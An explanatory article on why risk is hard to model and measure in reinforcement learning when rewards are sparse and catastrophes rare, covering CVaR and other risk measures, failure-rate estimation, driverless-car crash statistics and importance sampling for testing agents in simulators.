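# Why modelling risk in reinforcement learning is hard when rewards are sparse and catastrophes are rare

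## Reinforcement learning, sparse rewards and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying things and collecting numerical rewards. The aim is usually to maximise the average total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also aims to avoid very bad outcomes, even those too unlikely to affect the average much. A delivery robot that knocks someone down once in ten thousand trips has a good average reward but is still unfit for use. Such outcomes rarely appear in the data the agent learns from, and the mathematics that makes averages easy to optimise mostly fails for measures of risk.

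### The decision process

Researchers model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return, X, is the total reward. Some researchers let the process run forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, to keep the total finite. Higher returns are better, so catastrophes lie in the lower tail of the distribution of X.

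The value function V(s) is the average return that a policy collects from state s onwards. It obeys the Bellman equation,

V(s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

where a is the action that the policy takes in s, r is the reward for it, s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. The equation breaks a problem about whole episodes into problems about single steps. One can start at the end, work backwards, and in each state take the action that makes the right-hand side largest. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rest on some version of this.

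### Sparse rewards and sparse costs

Rewards are sparse when almost every step yields none. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) describes the usual case, in which the agent receives +1 when it completes the task and 0 otherwise. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines sparsity formally by representing the process as a graph with one edge for each possible transition. Reward density is the share of edges whose reward exceeds the baseline, normally zero, and the reward is sparse when that share is positive but far below 1.

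Reward density is a poor guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a map with 101 edges, three of which led to the goal, and then deleted one to four of the unrewarded edges, which raises the density. An agent moving at random for 200,000 steps reached the goal less often on the denser maps. They argue that the position of the rewards relative to the steps that lead to them matters more than the number of rewards.

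Their definition counts only rewards above the baseline, so it leaves out a penalty that arrives only when something goes wrong. Work on safety often records this penalty separately, as a cost. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) treats failure as a cost of 1 in the final state of a catastrophic episode. According to *AutoCost* (2023), costs that appear only on a violation have the same problem as sparse rewards. Both provide little signal, but a developer is much more likely to notice the problem with sparse rewards than with sparse costs.

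When positive rewards are sparse, success is hard to find. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model with 14 billion parameters, trained to repair real software bugs. When the run stopped after 146 steps, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. If every attempt in a group scores zero, training has no difference between them to reinforce, although the developers can at least see that the scores are bad.

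When costs are sparse, failure is hard to see and the scores look fine. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step example. A safe action brings reward 0 and cost 0, an unsafe action brings reward 1 and cost 1, and the permitted cost is 0. The agent plans with a model learned from data in which the unsafe event never occurred, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions and the agent takes the unsafe one. Real violations then keep raising the weight on cost, but this doesn't help because the weight multiplies a predicted cost that is the same for both actions.

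*Trial without Error* (2017) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning agents learn to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it. They may then forget to avoid it, because an agent has fewer failures to learn from as it becomes safer, whereas improving at its task gives it more successes. In experiments with the video game Pong, the rate at which the agent attempted catastrophic actions settled at a low level above zero and fell further only when the researchers switched learning off. They took this as strong evidence that the agent was forgetting what it had learned about catastrophes.

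Sparsity by itself does not change which policy is best. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) proves that spreading a cost over the steps of an episode, while keeping the total the same, does not change the optimal policy. The spread-out cost is easier to learn from, but a cost must be observed before it can be spread.

### A short route and a long route

Suppose an agent has two routes to its destination. The short route gives a return of 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, which gives −1,000. The long route always gives 9. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) has a similar example, in which a car speeding on a highway arrives sooner but occasionally hits a slippery patch.

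The average return of the short route is

0.9999 × 10 + 0.0001 × (−1,000) = 9.999 − 0.1 = 9.899,

against 9 for the long route. An agent that cares only about the average takes the short route. The catastrophe lowers its average by just 0.101. If the catastrophe returned −10,000 instead, the average would drop to 8.999 and even this agent would go the long way round.

A low-probability event therefore matters only if its effect is large. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) defines rare events as transitions that the environment forces on the agent with small probability, whatever action it takes, and that together have a large effect on the value function. This definition deliberately excludes infrequent, harmless events. For a risk-averse agent, a slightly different definition is useful: a rare event is an outcome with small probability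 p per episode that is severe enough to change which policy is best. Whether the catastrophe on the short route meets this definition depends on how the agent measures risk.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The two most common measures use a tail level α, the fraction of worst outcomes under consideration. Value at risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the return X, the smallest x for which the probability of X ≤ x is at least α. For the short route, VaR at α = 0.001 is 10. The catastrophe makes up only a tenth of the worst thousandth of episodes, so VaR is the return of an ordinary trip, and it would still be 10 if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse.

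Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. On the short route, the worst thousandth consists of the catastrophes, with probability 0.0001, and ordinary trips that make up the other 0.0009:

CVaR = (0.0001 × (−1,000) + 0.0009 × 10) / 0.001 = (−0.1 + 0.009) / 0.001 = −91.

At α = 0.1 there are many more ordinary trips in the tail:

CVaR = (0.0001 × (−1,000) + 0.0999 × 10) / 0.1 = (−0.1 + 0.999) / 0.1 = 8.99.

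When α is at least 0.0001, the formula simplifies to 10 − 0.101/α, because a catastrophe is 1,010 worse than an ordinary trip and catastrophes make up 0.0001/α of the tail. The preference flips at α = 0.101, where this expression equals 9.

| Tail level α | VaR, short route | CVaR, short route | CVaR, long route | Better route by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 9 | long |
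| 0.001 | 10 | −91 | 9 | long |
| 0.01 | 10 | −0.1 | 9 | long |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.99 | 9 | long, barely |
| 0.101 | 10 | 9 | 9 | equal |
| 1 | 10 | 9.899 | 9 | short |

Many papers write CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) state in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that this formula holds only if the distribution has no jump at the VaR. The short route has a very large jump there. At α = 0.001 the VaR is 10 and no return is higher, so the formula averages all returns and gives 9.899 instead of the correct value, −91.

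A second definition avoids the problem and is the one that most algorithms use:

CVaR = max over b of ( b − E[(b − X)⁺] / α ).

The term (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of b, or zero if it does not. With b = 10 and α = 0.001, only the catastrophe falls short, by 1,010, so the average shortfall is 0.101. Dividing by α gives 101, and 10 − 101 = −91 as before. Moving b in either direction lowers the result, to −91.9 at b = 9 and −1,090 at b = 11. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, note that the maximum always occurs at b = VaR.

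This form is attractive because fixing b leaves an ordinary average, which algorithms built for averages can work on. But the agent then has to keep track of the reward it has collected so far. And, as Luo and Delage point out, the reward in the new problem is zero at every step until the end, when the agent receives −(b − X)⁺. Posing a task this way therefore makes its rewards sparse, even if the original task gave plenty of feedback.

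### The entropic risk measure

The entropic risk measure takes another approach and weights every outcome through an exponential:

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], with β > 0.

A larger β gives more weight to the worst returns. As β goes to 0, the measure approaches the plain average, and as β goes to infinity, it approaches the worst possible outcome (*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, 2026). Some papers flip the sign, so that a negative β means caution, as in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025).

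On the short route, the entropic measure is about 9.83 at β = 0.001 and about −113 at β = 0.01. It falls to 9 near β = 0.0036, where the agent switches to the long route. Few people could have guessed that value of β, and it would change if someone rescaled the rewards, whereas "the worst thousandth of episodes" means the same thing in any units. The entropic measure, which Howard and Matheson brought to decision processes in 1972, has a computational advantage because it has its own version of the Bellman equation. Marthe and colleagues describe it as the only risk measure that one can optimise efficiently in these processes, and add that practitioners mostly prefer measures that are easier to interpret.

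### Static and iterated CVaR

All the CVaR figures so far apply the measure once, to the return of the whole episode. This is static CVaR. Iterated CVaR applies it afresh at every step to what follows. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, put CVaR in the Bellman equation where the average used to be,

V(s) = r(s, a) + CVaR[V(s′)],

and work backwards from the last step.

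Static and iterated CVaR differ on a variant of the short route in which the catastrophe requires two faults in a row. The brakes must fail and the vehicle must then meet an icy bend, each with probability 1 in 100. The chance of catastrophe is still 1 in 10,000 and the distribution of returns is unchanged, so static CVaR at α = 0.1 remains 8.99. Iterated CVaR is calculated backwards, starting after the brakes have failed. The icy bend has probability 0.01, which is a tenth of the worst tenth, so the value at that point is 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −91. One step earlier, brake failure also makes up a tenth of the worst tenth, so the value is 0.1 × (−91) + 0.9 × 10 = −0.1.

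The gap between 8.99 and −0.1 exists because each application of CVaR can multiply the probability of a bad branch by up to 1/α. Two applications at α = 0.1 turn a probability of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 100. The agent therefore prefers the long route at every α below about 0.318 under iterated CVaR, but only below 0.101 under static CVaR. The same multiplication also lets CVaR serve as protection against a wrong model.

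Du and colleagues recommend iterated CVaR where catastrophic states are unacceptable, as in flying an unmanned helicopter near workers, and static CVaR where a bad outcome costs money, as in finance. Deng and colleagues overstate the protection when they describe iterated CVaR as preventing the agent from entering catastrophic states at any point. In the original example, which has a single chance event, the two measures are equal, and both favour the short route at α = 0.2. The agent judges each policy by its worst possible return only in the limit as α goes to 0, which Du and colleagues call worst-path reinforcement learning.

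Iterated CVaR also has the practical advantage that the best action depends only on the current state. Under static CVaR, the best action generally also depends on the rewards already collected, because the measure is time-inconsistent and the ordinary Bellman equation fails for it. However, the values of iterated CVaR are hard to interpret, because it can give different scores to two processes with identical distributions of returns, as the two faults show.

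### Three kinds of hardness

Researchers in this field describe problems as hard or computationally demanding for three reasons, and addressing one may not help with the others.

The agent may need too many samples. The arithmetic for the short route was short because the probability of 0.0001 was known. An agent that does not know this probability has to learn it from episodes that nearly all look the same. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls it a challenge to estimate CVaR even for a fixed policy. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) proved that for any learner there are problems on which regret grows in proportion to 1/√α as α shrinks. Regret is the total amount by which a learner trails the best policy while it learns. At α = 0.001, that is a factor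 of about 32 over a learner that maximizes only the average.

Finding the best policy may take too much computation even when every probability is known. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and without a Bellman equation there may be no way to avoid searching through them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that maximising the average return under a cap on its variance is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) cites a similar proof from 2007 for optimising VaR. The entropic measure avoids this difficulty, and *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports that CVaR constraints add no complexity when the agent has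 a single objective, either reaching a target or earning a high long-run average reward. With several objectives, the problems become NP-hard.

Finally, the optimisation may stall. The standard method, CVaR policy gradient, runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α, and makes the actions in them less likely, in proportion to how far each return lies below the batch's α-quantile. Suppose an agent picks its route by tossing a coin, and runs batches of 1,000 episodes with α = 0.1. About 95% of the batches contain no catastrophe. In those, the lowest returns and the quantile are all 9, so every difference is zero and the policy does not change. Luo and Delage note that people often overlook this vanishing gradient because they assume continuous rewards. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identified a related failure called "blindness to success". When a policy's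 worst returns are all equal, the method can discard the good episodes in every batch and never learn from the strategy that produced them.

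## How many episodes it takes to measure a rare failure

Suppose the policy is fixed, so that every episode is an independent draw from the same distribution of returns. The simplest way to measure its failure rate is plain Monte Carlo: run n episodes and divide the number of failures by n. This estimate is correct on average for any failure probability p, but when p is small, a single estimate can be very far off relative to p.

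### Counting failures

Each episode adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a draw is p(1 − p). The average of n independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error,

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p this is almost exactly 1/√(np), and np is the expected number of failures. The precision therefore depends on how many failures the tester sees. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, however many episodes it takes to see them.

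On the short route, where p is 0.0001, a run of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no catastrophe, which makes the estimate zero. If one catastrophe occurs, the estimate is 0.001, which is ten times too high, and no value between the two is possible. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.0003, about three times the true value. It takes about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, and about a million to bring the relative error down to 10%, compared with 100 for an event that happens half the time.

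The agent may not need that much precision, because it only has to choose a route. The short route has the better CVaR when p is below α/1,010. At α = 0.01 this threshold is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true probability. A run of 30,000 episodes contains two or more catastrophes about 80% of the time, but would do so less than 4% of the time if p were at the threshold, so a run of that length is usually enough to choose the route. At α = 0.1 the threshold is 0.000099, within 1% of the true probability. The agent needs about 400 million episodes to bring the standard error down to half the gap between them, although choosing the wrong route would lower its CVaR by only 0.01.

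### A record with no failures

When nothing has gone wrong, the relative error is no help, because its formula contains the unknown p. A tester can still ask which values of p would make a clean record surprising. The chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After n clean episodes one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

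A thousand clean trips on the short route give an upper bound of 0.003 on p, thirty times the true probability. If p were 0.003, the short route would return only 6.97 on average, against 9 for the long one. Even an agent that ignores risk would need about 3,000 clean trips to justify taking the short route. Bounding p below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trips, and only about 5% of runs of that length on the short route would be clean.

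The bound only excludes high values of p. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes will usually complete 1,000 episodes without failing, just as a policy that never fails would. Random tests miss the failures of simulated agents for the same reason. We need prior assumptions to say how likely each remaining value of p is.

### Estimating CVaR

The usual estimate of CVaR sorts the n returns and averages the lowest αn. The other episodes only show where the tail begins. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, ten episodes enter the average. If K of them are catastrophes, the estimate is

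(K × (−1,000) + (10 − K) × 10) / 10 = 10 − 101K.

On the short route, the estimate is 10 when K is 0 (about 37% of runs), −91 when K is 1 (also about 37%), −192 when K is 2 (about 18%), and −293 or lower in the remaining 8%. The average over many runs is the correct value, −91, but the standard deviation is 101. In more than a third of runs, the agent would estimate a CVaR of 10 for the short route and choose it over the long route, which has a CVaR of 9, although the long route is better by 100. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the true value's magnitude takes about 1.2 million episodes.

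The second definition of CVaR shows where the extra error comes from. With b fixed at the VaR, the estimate is b minus the average shortfall divided by α, so its variance is approximately

Var[(b − X)⁺] / (α²n).

Dividing by α turns a small error in the average shortfall into a large error in CVaR. Over the same 10,000 trips, the average return has a standard deviation of 0.101. The CVaR estimate's standard deviation is a thousand times as large, so it would need a million times as many trips to match the average's absolute accuracy.

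If returns span a range R, the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given absolute accuracy grows only as 1/α. The shortfall is above zero in at most a fraction α of episodes, so its variance is at most αR², and the variance of the CVaR estimate from n episodes is at most about R²/(αn).

VaR is easier to measure at α = 0.001, but only because VaR at that level does not reflect the catastrophe. The estimate is 10 in practically every run of 10,000 episodes. At α = 0.0001 the true VaR is −1,000. The estimate equals −1,000 only if the run contains at least the expected number of catastrophes, which in long runs happens about half the time. Otherwise it is 10, and adding episodes does not help. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) states more generally that no estimator of VaR is guaranteed to converge where the quantile jumps at the chosen tail level.

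### Heavy tails

Every catastrophe on the short route returns −1,000. Suppose instead that 99% of catastrophes return −100 and 1% return −90,100. The average catastrophe is still −1,000, so the average return and the CVaR at α = 0.001 do not change. But severe catastrophes occur only once in a million trips on average. A run of a million trips contains about 100 catastrophes, enough to estimate their frequency to within 10%, but there is a 37% chance that none of them is severe. The estimated CVaR is then about −1 instead of −91, and nothing in the data would show that severe catastrophes are missing.

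A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become worse. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) reports that the estimate of CVaR for such a distribution typically has a much larger error than the estimate of the quantile. If the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, CVaR does not exist. Researchers have reported infinite-mean distributions in banks' operational losses.

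Finite variance is not enough to remove the problem. If the chance of a large error fell as fast as the tail of a Gaussian, raising confidence from 95% to 99.99% would take few extra samples. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* states that the chance can fall this fast only if the outcomes themselves have tails about as light as a Gaussian's. Its counterexample is the Pareto distribution, a common model of insurance losses, where one enormous loss in the sample can distort the whole average.

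Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, worked out the cost for continuous distributions. If the tail falls off at least exponentially, an error below ε takes a number of samples that grows as 1/(αε)² for small ε. For heavier tails they assume only that the average of |X|^q is finite for some q between 1 and 2, and the number then grows as

1/(αε)^(q/(q−1)).

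At q = 2 the exponent is still 2, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. At q = 1.5 the exponent is 3, and halving the error takes eight times as many. At q = 1.25 it takes 32 times as many.

To get these rates, Prashanth and colleagues change the estimator so that it discards any value beyond a limit, which rises as samples accumulate. This keeps a single huge loss from dominating the estimate, but it also removes the worst outcomes in the data. Setting the limit requires knowing an upper bound for the average of |X|^q beforehand, so a tester who knows little about the tail has no good way to choose the limit.

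### Bounds for a Markov cost process

An agent with a fixed policy generates a Markov cost process, a random sequence of states that each carry a cost. *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* (Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat, 2023) considers a tester who does not know the process but can restart it at will, and who wants to estimate the risk of the total discounted cost. It proves that, for any estimation method, some processes require at least on the order of 1/ε² observed transitions to get the error below ε. The same bound holds for the mean, the variance, VaR and CVaR.

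One of their proofs uses a single state with a Gaussian cost, whose mean is shifted up or down by an amount proportional to ε. Telling the two versions apart takes about 1/ε² samples. A shift moves the mean, VaR and CVaR of the total by the same amount, so the bound is the same for all three. This example contains no rare events, so it cannot show how many extra samples they require.

The other proof by Thoppe and colleagues, which covers VaR and CVaR, does account for rarity. It uses two states, one with zero cost and one with a very high cost. A tester whose run never enters the high-cost state cannot distinguish the process from one in which both states have zero cost. When the tail level α is small, the chance of never entering that state in n transitions is about exp(−αnε² ln(1/γ)), so n must grow as 1/(αε²). Thoppe and colleagues write the bound with a confidence level near 1, which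 makes the factor of 1/α easy to miss. The example is rather artificial, because the high cost grows extremely fast as ε shrinks.

For bounded costs, they give a method that comes close to the lower bound. The tester stops each run after T steps, records its total cost, and applies the usual CVaR estimate to these totals. Discounting keeps the omitted costs small, so T needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The number of runs that guarantees an error below ε grows as 1/(αε²), apart from a factor for the desired confidence. The dependence on ε is the same as for estimating the mean, but the 1/α factor multiplies the number of runs by a thousand at α = 0.001.

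The 1/ε² rate is also consistent with the 1/p rate of Monte Carlo. A 10% relative error means ε = p/10, and the variance of a single draw is about p, so the number of episodes needed is p/ε² = 100/p. Rarer failures need more episodes because the permitted error must shrink with p.

Guarantees of this kind can greatly overstate the number of episodes needed. For the short route at α = 0.001, with each trip treated as one step, Thoppe and colleagues' bound gives about 640 million trips for 95% confidence in an error below 9.1, while the actual variance implies that about 5 million are enough. The bound is higher because it has to cover every distribution with the same range, including those in which catastrophes fill the entire tail. But a tester who has not yet seen the tail cannot know that the smaller number is enough.

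### Counting crashes per mile

Driving provides real figures for this problem because governments count both crashes and miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the benchmark. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance.

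Comparing two similar rates takes even longer. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If its rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so demonstrating a 20% difference in injury rates would take 161 million miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

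*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters for fleets that are much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The objection hardly affects the 8.8 billion figure, which is based on 96 deaths, and doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula.

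A safer system is harder to test because it produces fewer informative events. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, apply the same reasoning to training, which averages over data to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust a neural network. Suppose that dangerous moments have probability ρ, and that ordinary driving is just as noisy but contributes nothing to the gradient on average. An estimate from all the data then has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that keeps only the contributions from the dangerous moments. This variance grows in inverse proportion to the probability, as in Monte Carlo. Liu and Feng call the growth exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in the probability.

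Discarding ordinary driving could therefore help a developer train a network, if they can recognise the dangerous moments. Liu and Feng point out in the 2022 preprint of the paper that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that it handled well. Discarding ordinary driving doesn't help someone who only counts failures, since miles without a failure add nothing to the count.

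### What a driverless fleet has measured

By June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The row for deaths is based on the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

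| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Relative error of Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 7% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 11% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 58% |
| Death | about 3 | no separate figure | – |

These miles are enough to measure the rate of injury crashes well. For serious injuries, they show a large improvement but give only a rough rate. A count of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below the human benchmark of 58, so the reduction is at least about 85% if that benchmark is accurate.

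Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is just short of the 275 million miles that the 3/n rule requires even with no deaths. According to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, the crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was then hit by another car. Waymo may not be to blame, but its statistics and the human ones both include such crashes. A single death raises the distance needed to show a rate below the national one from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and every further death raises it again. The comparison is rough, since the national rate also includes freeways and motorcycles.

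Splitting the data by city makes the estimates much less precise. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, had the same problem. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the overall rate was 68% below that of human drivers but 4% above it in Austin, where IIHS cautioned that the sample was small.

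The figures also combine many releases of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo says that separating them would leave too little data on each, and that it uses other tests to approve new releases. But each release is strictly a different policy, so the miles driven by older releases are evidence about a new one only to the extent that it behaves like them. An agent in training changes its policy far more often, sometimes after every batch of episodes.

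## Making rare failures frequent in a simulator

Much agent testing takes place in simulators, where the tester controls chance events such as ice on the road, gusts of wind, or a driver braking without warning. The tester can make these events as common as they like, observe how the agent copes, and then correct the results for the altered odds. This technique, called importance sampling, has reduced the number of test episodes needed by factors from about ten to more than 100,000. It works well only when the tester has a good idea of how failures happen. A wrong idea can produce an estimate of the failure rate that looks precise but is far too low.

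### Changing the odds and correcting for them

Let P(x) be the probability of an episode x under the true odds, and Q(x) its probability under the altered odds, which statisticians call the proposal. The tester draws episodes from the proposal and gives each one the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

An episode that the proposal makes 5,000 times as likely thus counts as 1/5,000 of an episode. The estimate of the failure probability is the average of w(x)C(x), where C(x) is 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. It is correct on average, or unbiased, because Q cancels:

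Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × C(x) = Σ P(x) C(x) = p.

The cancellation works only if Q(x) is above zero for every episode x that can end in failure. If the proposal rules out some of these episodes, their probability is missing from the total.

Suppose the tester raises the probability of catastrophe on the short route from p = 0.0001 to q = 0.5. Each catastrophe then has a weight of p/q = 0.0002. A single episode's estimate of p has variance p²/q − p², which equals p² when q is 0.5, so the relative error after n episodes is 1/√n. A hundred episodes therefore give a relative error of 10%, while sampling under the true odds would need a million episodes to match it. The same hundred episodes estimate CVaR at α = 0.001 with a standard deviation of about 10, because the average shortfall depends only on the catastrophes.

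At q = 1 the error vanishes, since every episode is a catastrophe and contributes exactly 0.0001. More generally, the zero-variance proposal produces only failures, each in proportion to its true probability:

Q*(x) = P(x) C(x) / p.

Writing down this proposal requires knowing p, which is what the tester wants to find out. The calculation for the short route has the same problem, because its weight of 0.0002 is the true probability divided by 0.5.

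Importance sampling becomes useful when the tester knows how likely the causes are but not which combinations cause failure. In the variant with two faults, a tester might know that the brakes fail on 1 trip in 100 and that 1 bend in 100 is icy, but not that the two together are catastrophic. If the tester raises both probabilities to one half, a quarter of the episodes end in catastrophe, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 300 episodes give an estimate of the probability of catastrophe with a relative error of 10%.

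The best proposal also depends on what the tester wants to measure. Raising the probability of catastrophe to 0.5 does not make the estimate of the short route's average return more precise. The standard deviation per episode stays at 10.1, because ordinary trips account for nearly all of the average and the tester now sees half as many of them. The best probability for estimating the average is about 0.01, which lowers the standard deviation to 2.0.

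### When the tester knows how often the event strikes

Frank and colleagues consider a tester who knows the probability of a rare event but not its consequences. In state s, the event occurs with probability ε(s). Otherwise, the next state follows the normal dynamics, which depend on the agent's action. The tester can change only the event's probability, from ε to some ε̂. Each transition is then weighted by its true probability divided by its simulated probability, which is ε/ε̂ if the event occurred and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it did not. The other terms cancel, so the tester needs no model of the normal dynamics or of what happens after a failure.

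Their algorithm also finds a good rate by itself. It starts at ε̂ = 1/2 and keeps two running averages for each state: T, the part of the state's value that comes from rare events, and U, the part that comes from everything else. After every step it sets

ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|),

within limits that keep the rate away from 0 and 1. On the short route T is −0.1 and U is 9.999, so the rate would settle near 0.01, the best value for the average return.

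Frank and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of a state from the reward and the estimated value of the next state. On small random processes with a rare-event probability of 0.001, their algorithm gave better estimates, even though the ordinary method ran 2,300 steps for each step of theirs. They then evaluated a simple policy for a telecommunications network of ten cities joined by nine links. Each link failed about once in four years, and because there were no spare routes, any failure left traffic undelivered. Their algorithm settled on a simulated failure rate of about once every 54 days for each link and converged quickly, while the ordinary method needed longer runs to reach the same value.

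All of this depends on knowing the true rate. If the rare event is twice as common as the tester believes, its weights and its estimated effect will both be half what they should be. An engineer may have good records of cable failures, but Frank and colleagues expect such rates to be difficult to learn from data in practice. Their definition of a rare event also excludes a crash the agent causes by misjudging a gap, which has no rate anyone could look up beforehand.

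### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind dealt with failures whose causes the tester does not know. Their tester controls only the starting conditions x, such as the shape of a race track or the posture of a robot, and cannot see the remaining randomness. A neural network called the failure predictor estimates f(x), the probability that an episode starting from x ends in failure.

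It seems natural to test each starting condition in proportion to P(x)f(x), its share of all failures. But this is no better than random testing if every start has some chance of failure. The variance depends on the average squared draw,

Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x),

and putting Q(x) = P(x)f(x)/p into this expression gives p, the same as under the true odds. Fairly safe starts become so scarce in the tests that an occasional failure from one of them carries an enormous weight. The expression is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), which is why the proposal uses the square root.

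Suppose that 1 trip in 100 starts on ice, and that the agent fails once in 100 icy starts and once in a million other starts. Icy starts then account for 99% of failures. If the tester starts 99% of the tests on ice, estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 990,000 episodes, the same as random testing. The square-root rule starts half of the tests on ice and needs about 39,000 episodes. When there is no hidden randomness, f(x) is always 0 or 1, so taking its square root changes nothing and the rule gives the zero-variance proposal.

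The predictor needs failures to learn from. In one of the two test domains, a simulated humanoid had to stand without falling, and after 300,000 episodes of training the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on episodes from earlier in training, when the agent fell much more often, and gave it the stage of training as an input. The predictor's estimates of the final agent's failure rate can be ten times too high everywhere without changing the proposal, because only the relative danger of the starting conditions matters.

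To find a single failure, they drew a batch of starting conditions, ran the one that the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent fell. For the humanoid, this took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours. They also tried repeating the starts that had led to falls during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes, and for one agent it found no failures, although that agent could still fall from other starts.

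Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to include every way of failing in the right proportion. With 95% confidence, the predictor gave an estimate within a factor of 3 of the true rate after 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. Using the predictor made estimation 34 times faster and the search for a failure about 3,100 times faster. In simulated driving, estimation was about 14 times faster and the search about 198 times faster.

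They also used the estimates to choose among 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. After random testing, 36 had never failed, so a tester could only pick one of those at random. Using the predictor quickly identified the weaker ones and led to an agent more than three times as reliable.

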